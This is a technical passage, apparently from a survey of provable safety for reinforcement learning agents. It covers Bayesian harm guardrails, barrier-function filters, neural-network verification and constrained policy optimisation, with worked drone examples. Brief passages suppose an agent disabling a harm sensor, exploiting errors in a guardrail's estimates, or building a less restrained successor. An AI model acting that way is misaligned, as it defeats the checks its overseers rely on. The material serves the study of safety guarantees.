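Unlucky data can make the true theory look improbable, but there is a limit to how often this happens. Let $m(z)$ be the probability of the next observation $z$, averaged over all theories according to their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by $P_{i^*}(z)/m(z)$, so it multiplies the reciprocal of that posterior, $W_t$, by $m(z)/P_{i^*}(z)$. Since the true theory generates the observations,

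$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}\mid z_{1:t}]=W_t\sum_{z:\,P_{i^*}(z)>0}P_{i^*}(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{P_{i^*}(z)}\;\le\;W_t.$$

The certificate argument from model checking now applies to the quantity $\delta P(i^*)W_t$. It is never negative, it does not rise in expectation, and it starts at $\delta$. It reaches 1 when the true theory's posterior falls to $\delta P(i^*)$. The probability that this ever happens is therefore at most $\delta$, a result known as Ville's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

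$$P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})\ge\delta P(i^*)\quad\text{for all } t.$$

If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, then with 95% probability its posterior never falls below 0.0005, however long the agent runs.

This limit cannot be tightened much. Suppose the true theory gives a calm first day a probability of 5%, its only rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. In the 5% of cases where the first day is calm, the true theory's posterior drops from 0.01 to about 0.000505 and stays there.

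### Two bounds on harm

The first bound follows in one step. The true theory's harm prediction equals its posterior times that prediction, divided by its posterior. Replacing the divisor by its lower limit, and the product by the largest such product among all theories, gives the weak bound:

$$h_{i^*}(x)\;\le\;\sup_i\frac{P(i\mid Z_{1:t})\,h_i(x)}{\delta P(i^*)}.$$

The second bound ignores theories whose posterior is below the cut-off $\delta P(i^*)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is never among them, so the highest harm prediction among the remaining theories is at least as high as the true theory's. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly larger set, which contains every theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories, with $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$. This set is finite and always contains the most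 probable theory.

Suppose the drone could fly through a gap between two buildings. The operator has four theories of the wind and assumes the true one had a prior of at least 0.01. With $\delta=0.05$, the cut-off is 0.0005.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Contribution to the weak bound | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.96 | 0.1% | 1.92 | Yes |
| Gusty | 0.0389 | 2% | 1.56 | Yes |
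| Turbulent | 0.001 | 30% | 0.60 | Yes |
| Vortex | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.02 | No |

The weak bound is 1.92, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The vortex theory contributes only $0.0001\times0.1/0.0005=0.02$ to it, but the calm theory's small risk is multiplied by nearly 2,000. The second bound is 30%, which comes from the turbulent theory.

Averaging the four predictions, weighted by their posteriors, gives a risk of 0.2%. With a threshold of 1%, a guardrail that used this average would let the drone through, while one that used the second bound would stop it. An operator who fully trusted the prior should use the average, which would then be the correct probability of harm given the data. The second bound also protects an operator if the turbulent theory is true.

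With probability at least $1-\delta$, both bounds hold at all times and in all contexts simultaneously. But like shields that ignore past risks, they limit the risk of each action, not the total risk over a whole run.

### Independent data

A simpler rule works if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories predict the same distribution. The true theory's posterior then tends to 1, so after some number $N$ of observations it exceeds every other. From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Because the true theory has the larger posterior,

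$$P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau\mid Z_{1:t})\,h_{\tilde\tau}(x)\;\ge\;P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})\,h_{i^*}(x),$$

and dividing by $P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})$ shows that $\tilde\tau$ predicts at least the true risk.

The theorem does not give $N$, so the operator cannot tell when the protection begins. Suppose 2% of flights enter the buffer, the true theory has a prior of 0.01, and a rival theory with a prior of 0.99 predicts 1%. The true theory needs about 1,200 flights on average to overtake its rival. In the table above, the rule would choose the calm theory and report a risk of 0.1%, which is a serious underestimate if the turbulent theory is true.

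Assuming independent data is also unrealistic for a learning agent, because the agent's choices change the data it sees. The bounds for dependent data do not require this assumption.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten random yes-or-no features, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted. An action's average reward was the number of counted features it had, and rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knew the features but not the vector, so it started with $2^{10}=1{,}024$ theories, one for each possible vector, with equal priors.

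If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward of a typical episode's best action, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. An action whose average reward equalled the limit caused an explosion half the time, and one whose average was two points lower caused one 2.3% of the time. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every action. The comparison covered 10,000 episodes at several thresholds.

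| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability (a benchmark that knows the hidden vector) | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds; frequent explosions and usually less reward than the benchmark at higher ones |
| Second bound, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejected almost every action, so few explosions and little reward |
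| Second bound, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rejected few actions and exploded often |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the second bound with low $\alpha$ |

For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the second bound performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, but the theorem does not cover these values. Each theory's prior was about 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing for $\alpha$ above 0.001, and 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. The agent could do almost nothing at the values the theorem covers.

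In a separate test with random actions, the second bound exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem required. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, so a guardrail can be accurate on average and still underestimate the risk of dangerous actions.

### If the true theory is missing

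The bounds fail if the agent gives the true theory zero prior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories: that it lands heads 60% of the time, or that it lands heads 40% of the time. Its posterior will forever swing between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the proposal, argues that assuming the list contains a correct theory restates the original problem. Confirming the assumption would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which a safety guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The critique adds that an approximately correct theory does not help. That claim is too strong for independent data, where Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. However, a theory that predicts ordinary data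 well can still be wrong about a rare harm.

A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it leaves less prior probability for each theory. Some priors halve with every extra bit in a theory's description, so a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior near $10^{-30}$. With $\delta=0.05$, the cut-off is then about $4\times10^{-32}$. Data can still exclude wrong theories, because the evidence from successive observations multiplies. If 1% of flights enter the buffer, a rival that predicts 2% and starts with the same prior falls below a cut-off of 0.0005 after about 2,400 flights on average, and below $4\times10^{-32}$ after about 23,000.

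No amount of data can rule out a theory that agrees with the true one on everything observed so far but predicts disaster from an untried action. An agent that guards against such theories may therefore be too cautious. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

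*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) turns this kind of overcaution into a safety mechanism. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible. Its prior covers all computable environments, including ones in which a new event brings $-L$ forever, and past data cannot rule these out. When the predicted value of continuing falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. The idea builds on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), in which the agent considers the most likely theories that together make up, for example, 95% of its belief, and plans for the worst of them.

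The safety theorem applies to any event $E$ that a program of length $K(E)$ can recognise. If $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$ for a fixed constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to list the harmful events in advance, but the theorem assumes that the agent's prior includes the true environment. If $E$ takes 50 bits to describe, $L$ must be at least about $10^{15}$ times an unspecified constant, and the bound on how often the mentor must take over for safety grows in proportion to $L$. The agent is also uncomputable, avoids harmless novelty as well as danger, and might build a successor without the same restraint.

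### If the posterior is only approximate

A computer can calculate the posterior exactly for 1,024 theories but not for a realistic list, and finding the plausible set is even harder. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the required probabilities. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that these estimates approach the true posterior as computing power grows, even without more data, so safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. The paper acknowledges that the agent might meanwhile learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

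Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses how such errors grow. Let $\eta$ be the network's average excess prediction error per training episode, in bits, $w$ the prior of the true environment, and $\kappa$ the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes any history more likely than it was in training. The contribution of the approximation to the error in the true environment can then be of order

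$$\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$, $\kappa=10$ and $w=0.01$, this is 1 bit, a thousand times the training error. If training never included an action that the agent now takes, $\kappa$ is infinite. Suwandi proves that the combined penalty is unavoidable for some environments. A planner makes the problem worse because it favours actions whose results the network overestimates. Suwandi also derives a cautious threshold for handing control to a mentor. With this threshold, the agent hands over at least whenever it would have done so using the exact posterior. To use it, the designer needs a bound on the network's error in the current situation.

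### If harm is hard to define

The proposal also assumes that data about harm is available, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce it to future work. They suggest that the posterior could cover several interpretations of a safety rule written in ordinary language, so that the guardrail can follow the most cautious plausible one. The guardrail cannot protect against a harm that every interpretation omits.

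Bounding harm is harder because the data contain only records of harm, which can be wrong. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the system records it. While the sensor works, both theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its initial value. If an agent disables the sensor, later data favour the theory about records. Until then, the plausible set very probably contains both theories if $\alpha$ is small enough. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper, provided the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

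Even a precise definition may not allow perfect enforcement. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The result does not show how often a guardrail would err in practice.

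A prediction can also change the event it describes. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) gives the example of a start-up whose investors read a forecast of its success. Forecasts of 10% and 90% might each be accurate because investors act on them, so a system that chose between them would influence the start-up's chance of success. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that the system doesn't choose which forecast to give.

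### Safety relative to the posterior

The guardrail is part of a programme called Scientist AI, which aims to build systems that predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a predictor to check the actions of other AI systems. The predictor would also reject questions whose premise has almost zero probability, because conditional probabilities then become undefined.

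Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop a different guarantee for this predictor. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, by at least a set threshold compared with withholding it. They measure safety by the exact posterior, whereas the 2024 bounds concern harm under the true theory. They say their theorems do not settle whether the data suffice for the posterior to reflect a hazard. They handle approximation error with safety margins and abstention.

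Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. This probability is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can raise that share. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, 10,000 independent errors with a probability of 1% each would all occur together with probability $10^{-20{,}000}$. But errors in a single neural network can share a cause, and the paper does not rely on independence. Neither factor can be directly computed in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a number for any real system.

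Small risks can also accumulate over many answers. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the whole deployment and suggest dividing it among the answers, much as a risk-budget shield divides its budget among future states. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe. A drone in mid-air cannot safely do nothing, so its guardrail needs a fallback policy, such as an emergency landing, and separate evidence that the fallback is safe.

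## How is safety proved for neural networks acting in continuous environments?

Model checking computes a value for every state. A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. Dividing them into cells is practical only when there are few variables. At 100 cells per variable, position and speed along one line give 10,000 cells, while a six-variable model of a drone gives a trillion. Checking only the centre of each cell also leaves the rest of the cell unchecked.

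Safety proofs for continuous systems combine a function that marks out the safe states with an argument that covers every state between the ones a computer checks. If the policy or the function is a neural network, the computer must also bound the network's output over whole regions of states.

### Control-invariant sets

A control-invariant set contains only permitted states, and from each of them some action keeps the system inside the set. The largest such set is the safe set for a risk limit of zero.

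Suppose a drone flies straight at a building. Let $d$ be its distance from the buffer, $v$ its speed towards it and $A$ its maximum deceleration. Under full braking it stops after $v^2/(2A)$ metres, so it can stay out of the buffer exactly when

$$h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{2A}\;\ge\;0.$$

With $A=5$ metres per second squared, a drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres, and one flying at 15 needs 22.5.

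To see that this set is invariant, suppose the drone brakes fully. Its distance $d$ and its stopping distance $v^2/(2A)$ both shrink at rate $v$, so the spare distance $h$ stays constant and the drone stops $h$ metres from the buffer. If $h$ is negative, no policy can prevent a violation.

Wind shrinks the set. If gusts can accelerate the drone towards the building at up to 1 metre per second squared, its net braking can fall from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, and it then needs 28.1 metres to stop from 15 metres per second.

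### Reachability, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Braking has a simple formula, but most systems do not. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest invariant set numerically. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from the buffer, negative inside it, and let $D(s)$ be the closest the drone will ever come if it acts as safely as possible against the worst possible wind. The safe set contains the states with $D(s)\ge0$. If the state changes at rate $f(s,a,w)$ under action $a$ and wind $w$, then $D$ satisfies

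$$\min\Big\{\ell(s)-D(s),\;\max_a\min_w \nabla D(s)\cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\}=0.$$

The second term is the rate at which $D$ changes under the best action and the worst wind. The equation means that the drone either is at its closest point now or can act so that $D$ does not fall. In the braking example without wind, $D$ equals $h$ while the drone is moving towards the building.

A program solves this equation on a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) puts the practical limit at about four variables. Set-based reachability requires less computation. It encloses all possible next states in a simple shape and checks that the shape lies inside a known invariant set. For most shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but simple shapes fit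 irregular sets poorly.

A Lyapunov function, like the one in the earlier pendulum example, defines an invariant region from which the system always settles at a target state. If that region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. However, a system that never settles, such as a drone that circles a building forever, may also be safe even though it has no Lyapunov function.

A control barrier function drops the demand that the system settle. It is a function $h$ that is negative in every unsafe state. Suppose the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that the state changes at rate $m(s)+b(s)a$. In every state with $h(s)\ge0$, some action must satisfy

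$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\;\ge\;-\kappa\,h(s)$$

for a fixed $\kappa>0$. The left-hand side is the rate of change of $h$, so $h$ can fall only in proportion to its current value. After $t$ seconds it is at least $h(s_0)e^{-\kappa t}$, which never drops below zero.

| Method | Required knowledge of the dynamics | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Full equations and a bound on disturbances | Practical only up to about four variables |
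| Lyapunov function | Equations under a fixed policy, or bounds on their error | Applies only to systems that settle |
| Control barrier function | Equations in which the action enters linearly, and a bound on disturbances | No general and cheap way to find $h$ |

### Changing an action as little as possible

A barrier function can correct a learning agent's actions. If the agent proposes $a_{\text{agent}}$, the filter solves

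$$\min_a \|a-a_{\text{agent}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\ge-\kappa h(s).$$

Because the constraint is linear in $a$, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve fast enough to run the filter at every step. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, the filter doesn't change it.

In the braking example, let $u$ be the drone's acceleration towards the building. The constraint becomes

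$$u\le A\Big(\frac{\kappa h}{v}-1\Big).$$

Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second with $A=5$ and $\kappa=0.5$, and the agent's proposed action is to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared.

| Distance from the buffer | Spare distance $h$ | Highest permitted $u$ | Filter's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 5 | 2 (unchanged) |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 | −2.5 |
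| 10 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

Full braking satisfies the constraint throughout the safe set, so the filter always finds a solution. A larger $\kappa$ lets the drone approach faster and brake later.

The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously. Suppose it updates only once a second, and the drone is 4.1 metres from the buffer, moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The formula permits full acceleration then. A second later, the drone is 0.6 metres from the buffer and moving at 6 metres per second, but it needs 3.6 metres to stop. A digital controller must therefore update much more often or use a condition that covers the whole interval between updates.

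Model predictive control avoids the search for $h$. At each step, the program looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe and ends in a small set known to be invariant, such as the states in which the drone hovers in place. The drone carries out the first action and then plans again. If the program finds no new plan, the drone follows the rest of the old one.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

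The quadratic program is an example of projection, which changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement, like a post-shield, swaps an unsafe action for any safe one, such as a random safe action or one from a backup controller. Masking, like a pre-shield, lets the agent choose only from safe actions.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover while moving in a vertical plane. They gave all three the same invariant set and trained agents with five algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. None of the protected agents violated the constraints, but the unprotected agents still violated them after training had converged.

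On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and was rarely needed. Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. Several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost none. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection's optimisation without a solution. Masking is simple when the agent has a short list of actions, but for continuous actions the benchmark's version needs a box of safe actions centred on the middle of the full range. If the safe actions lie to one side, the box excludes many of them.

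The results also depended on how the agent learned from a correction. Penalizing the agent whenever the safety check intervened gave the highest reward for both replacement and projection, higher even than the average of the unprotected agents. Könighofer and colleagues had advised crediting the reward to the action the agent carried out. In this benchmark, that helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions more, and that this particularly disrupts PPO because it relies on data from its current policy.

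The benchmark covers two stabilisation tasks, so the ranking could differ for a drone that has to steer around buildings. The absence of violations follows from the invariant set and the assumed limit on disturbances.

### Bounding a network's output over a region

All three methods treat the policy as a black box. Proving that a network is safe by itself, or using a network as the function $h$, requires a verifier that bounds the network's output for every input in a region.

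Most of these networks alternate weighted sums with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1).$$

Suppose $y$ is an acceleration command and we want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at $x=0.5$.

**Interval bounds** treat each neuron separately. Both neurons output values between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most $1-0=1$. This bound is too loose because the first neuron reaches 1 only at $x=1$, where the second also equals 1.

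**Linear relaxation** keeps track of $x$. The first neuron lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le(x+1)/2$. The second lies above $\alpha(2x-1)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1/4$,

$$y\;\le\;\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{2x-1}{4}=0.75.$$

The choice of slope matters, since $\alpha=0$ would give a bound of 1 again.

**Branch and bound** splits the problem when the bound is still too loose. We split at $x=0$, where the first neuron switches on. For $x\le0$, both neurons output 0, so $y=0$. For $x\ge0$, the first neuron equals $x$, and $\alpha=1/2$ gives

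$$y\;\le\;x-\frac{2x-1}{2}=0.5.$$

Both cases are below 0.6, which completes the proof. In a large network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the rule, or run out of time. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases.

### What verifiers can do now

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can verify every such network in polynomial time unless P = NP. This does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially or that the networks engineers use are hard to verify.

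*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest competition, describes a benchmark that shows why verification is difficult. The benchmark turns 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a network whose inputs each stand for a true-or-false variable. One half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that always gave the right answer would therefore also solve 3-SAT. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided all 100 of these instances, which had up to 100 variables.

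α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation, a search for good slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, either by a proof or by a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Network size | Instances decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Learned invariant sets for control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 parameters, 2–6 state variables | 12 of 12 |
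| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 parameters, 6 state variables | 80 of 80 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | Convolutional networks with 7 layers | 38 of 60 |

The number of parameters is not the only limit, since the tool handled every instance with the largest network in the table but failed on many with far smaller transformers. The network's architecture and the size of the input region also matter. The image benchmarks cover small changes to one picture, whereas cersyve requires a proof for the entire bounded state space of a control task. The scores also depend on how instances were selected. The transformer benchmark excludes instances that a simple method could already prove, and the last benchmark deliberately includes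 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds.

The control benchmarks are the most relevant to reinforcement learning, but their networks are tiny. Cersyve combines the policy and the dynamics in a single network, and the verifier must prove that the learned set contains only permitted states and that the system stays inside it. α,β-CROWN proved both properties for six networks and found counterexamples for the other six. LSNC-ReLU replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor. The proof therefore applies to that network, and extending it to the real aircraft would require a bound on the difference between the two.

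Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one answer and another tool, NeuralSAT, for 94, because the answers were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Errors in proofs are harder to detect because the correct answers are generally unknown, so a claimed proof counts unless another tool produces a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

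### Learned certificates for random dynamics

An invariant set requires a limit on disturbances. When the model instead specifies the probabilities of disturbances, a certificate can bound the probability of a violation, as in model checking. Unlike in model checking, the certificate's values can't be listed state by state, so researchers train a neural network to represent the certificate.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, consider policies that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. To prove that a policy succeeds with probability at least $\rho$, the network has to represent a non-negative function $V$ with three properties:

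- $V\le1$ in every starting state.
- $V\ge\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever $V<\frac{1}{1-\rho}$, the expected value of $V$ after one step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

For $\rho=99\%$, $V$ must rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the drone can enter the buffer. Rescaling the earlier certificate argument shows that this happens with probability at most 1%. The fixed decrease also prevents the drone from wandering forever without reaching its goal.

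Training a network on sampled states does not guarantee these properties everywhere, so the method alternates between learning and verification:

1. Train a policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then train a network to satisfy the three properties at sampled states.
2. Divide the state space into cells and bound $V$ over each cell to check the first two properties.
3. At the centre of each cell, compute an upper bound on the expected next value of $V$. Require it to be below the smallest value of $V$ in the cell by a margin that covers the cell's other points.
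4. If a cell fails but a finer division might help, split it. Otherwise, add the failing state to the training data as a counterexample, retrain the certificate and the policy, and check again.

The margin in step 3 is $\tau K$, where $\tau$ is the cell size and $K$ bounds how fast the values can change between neighbouring states. $K$ depends on the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the dynamics. With $K=50$ and $\tau=0.01$, the expected value must fall by more than 0.5, so a steep certificate requires very small cells.

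The certificate $V$ must be steep to prove a high success probability. For $\rho=99.9999\%$, it must rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of $V$, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. This and tighter Lipschitz bounds allowed them to verify success probabilities as high as 99.9999%. The proof requires the equations of motion and the noise distribution, and assumes that the noise is bounded.

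### How far certificates scale

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) combines training and verification for continuous-time systems. The training loss measures the worst possible violation of the certificate's conditions in every cell, using bounds like those in the two-neuron example. If the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. When $V$ is at most 1 at the start and at least $\beta$ in unsafe states, the success probability is at least $1-1/\beta$, so $\beta=20$ guarantees at least 95%.

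The table shows the times for a 95% guarantee. The first four rows use geometric Brownian motion, a simple model of random growth that extends easily to more variables. In the last three rows, the program trained the policy together with the certificate.

| System | State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random growth | 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Random growth | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
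| Random growth | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Random growth | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |
| Pendulum that must swing up | 2 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | 68,502 | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

A 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains first and verifies afterwards, certified both two-variable systems in the comparison but ran out of memory at three variables. The new method handles more variables, but adding a fifth still multiplied the time by 27. The aircraft result is notable because the simulated XV-15 must switch safely from near-hover to forward flight in turbulence, although the model covers only three variables of its motion.

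For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. They certified a ten-variable system in 94 seconds using a million sampled states. With confidence $1-10^{-9}$, the certificate's conditions hold outside a region containing at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. The reported success probability of more than 99.99% follows only if the conditions also hold inside that region.

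With uniform sampling, 0.013% is a share of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube with that volume spans 41% of the range of every variable, so a policy could spend much of its time there. *From Global to Local* (2026) gives similar guarantees for learned reachability and notes that its bounds apply to the distribution from which it samples states, which may differ from the one the controller meets in operation.

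*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) covers the case where the equations of motion are also unknown. It replaces them with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe. Before each action, a shield uses the world model to simulate possible futures. If too many of them contain a safety violation, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

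By Hoeffding's inequality, about 920 simulated futures are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the risk in the world model is at most five percentage points above the estimate. The sampling error does not depend on the number of state variables, so the method can work with camera images. But more simulations cannot correct a world model that predicts the wrong dynamics, and the backup policy is itself a learned network that may fail. In experiments, the shield greatly reduced violations compared with other safe learning algorithms but did not rule them out.

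## Do deep reinforcement learning algorithms keep their constraints in experiments?

Learned certificates work for systems with a few state variables, but the policy for a simulated humanoid in a typical benchmark receives hundreds of inputs at every step. Developers who train neural-network policies for such robots usually settle for a limit on expected cost and use one of two designs. Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the penalty's weight during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits how much each update can change the policy and requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit. The violation bounds for finite models do not apply to either design.

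### Why the penalty oscillates

Let $J_C(\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$, $d$ the limit and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. After each batch of episodes, a Lagrangian method improves the policy's reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost and then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+K\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big]_+.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adding this rule to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO takes little extra code. The finite-model algorithm used the same rule, but it could compute the best policy for each weight. Training moves a neural network only a small step towards that policy, so its cost lags behind changes in the weight.

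Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost stays steady when the weight $\lambda$ is 5. In each round, the cost changes by $2(5-\lambda)$, and then $\lambda$ changes by 0.1 times the cost's excess over the limit.

| Update | Cost | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 47.4 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 24.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 25.6 | 0.1 |

The weight keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, even while the cost is falling. By the time the cost is back at the limit, the weight is twice what it should be, so the cost drops far below the limit. The weight then shrinks too much and the cycle starts again. The average cost over the cycle is 25, so the net violation is almost zero, yet nearly half of the policies exceed the limit.

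Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering and saw overshoot or slow oscillations in most of the environments they tried. The update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods do not rule out overshoot or oscillations, because they assume that the weight changes more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

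A larger $K$ shortens and shrinks the oscillations, but it also makes the weight jump between extremes and lowers the final reward. Stooke and colleagues instead add a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds when the cost is rising, a combination known as a PID controller. In the example above, adding 0.3 times the current excess to the weight lowers the peak cost from 47 to 37 and brings the cost within one unit of the limit after eight updates. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments on four simulated tasks, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training across a wide range of settings.

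On tasks with a limit of 25, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most algorithms still struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the limit. Some newer methods use a second network to give each state its own weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this can make the oscillations worse, partly because the network may spread the penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby.

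### The violation bound of constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to come close to satisfying the constraint, not just the last one. CPO therefore calculates a new penalty weight from scratch at each update. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d \quad\text{and}\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

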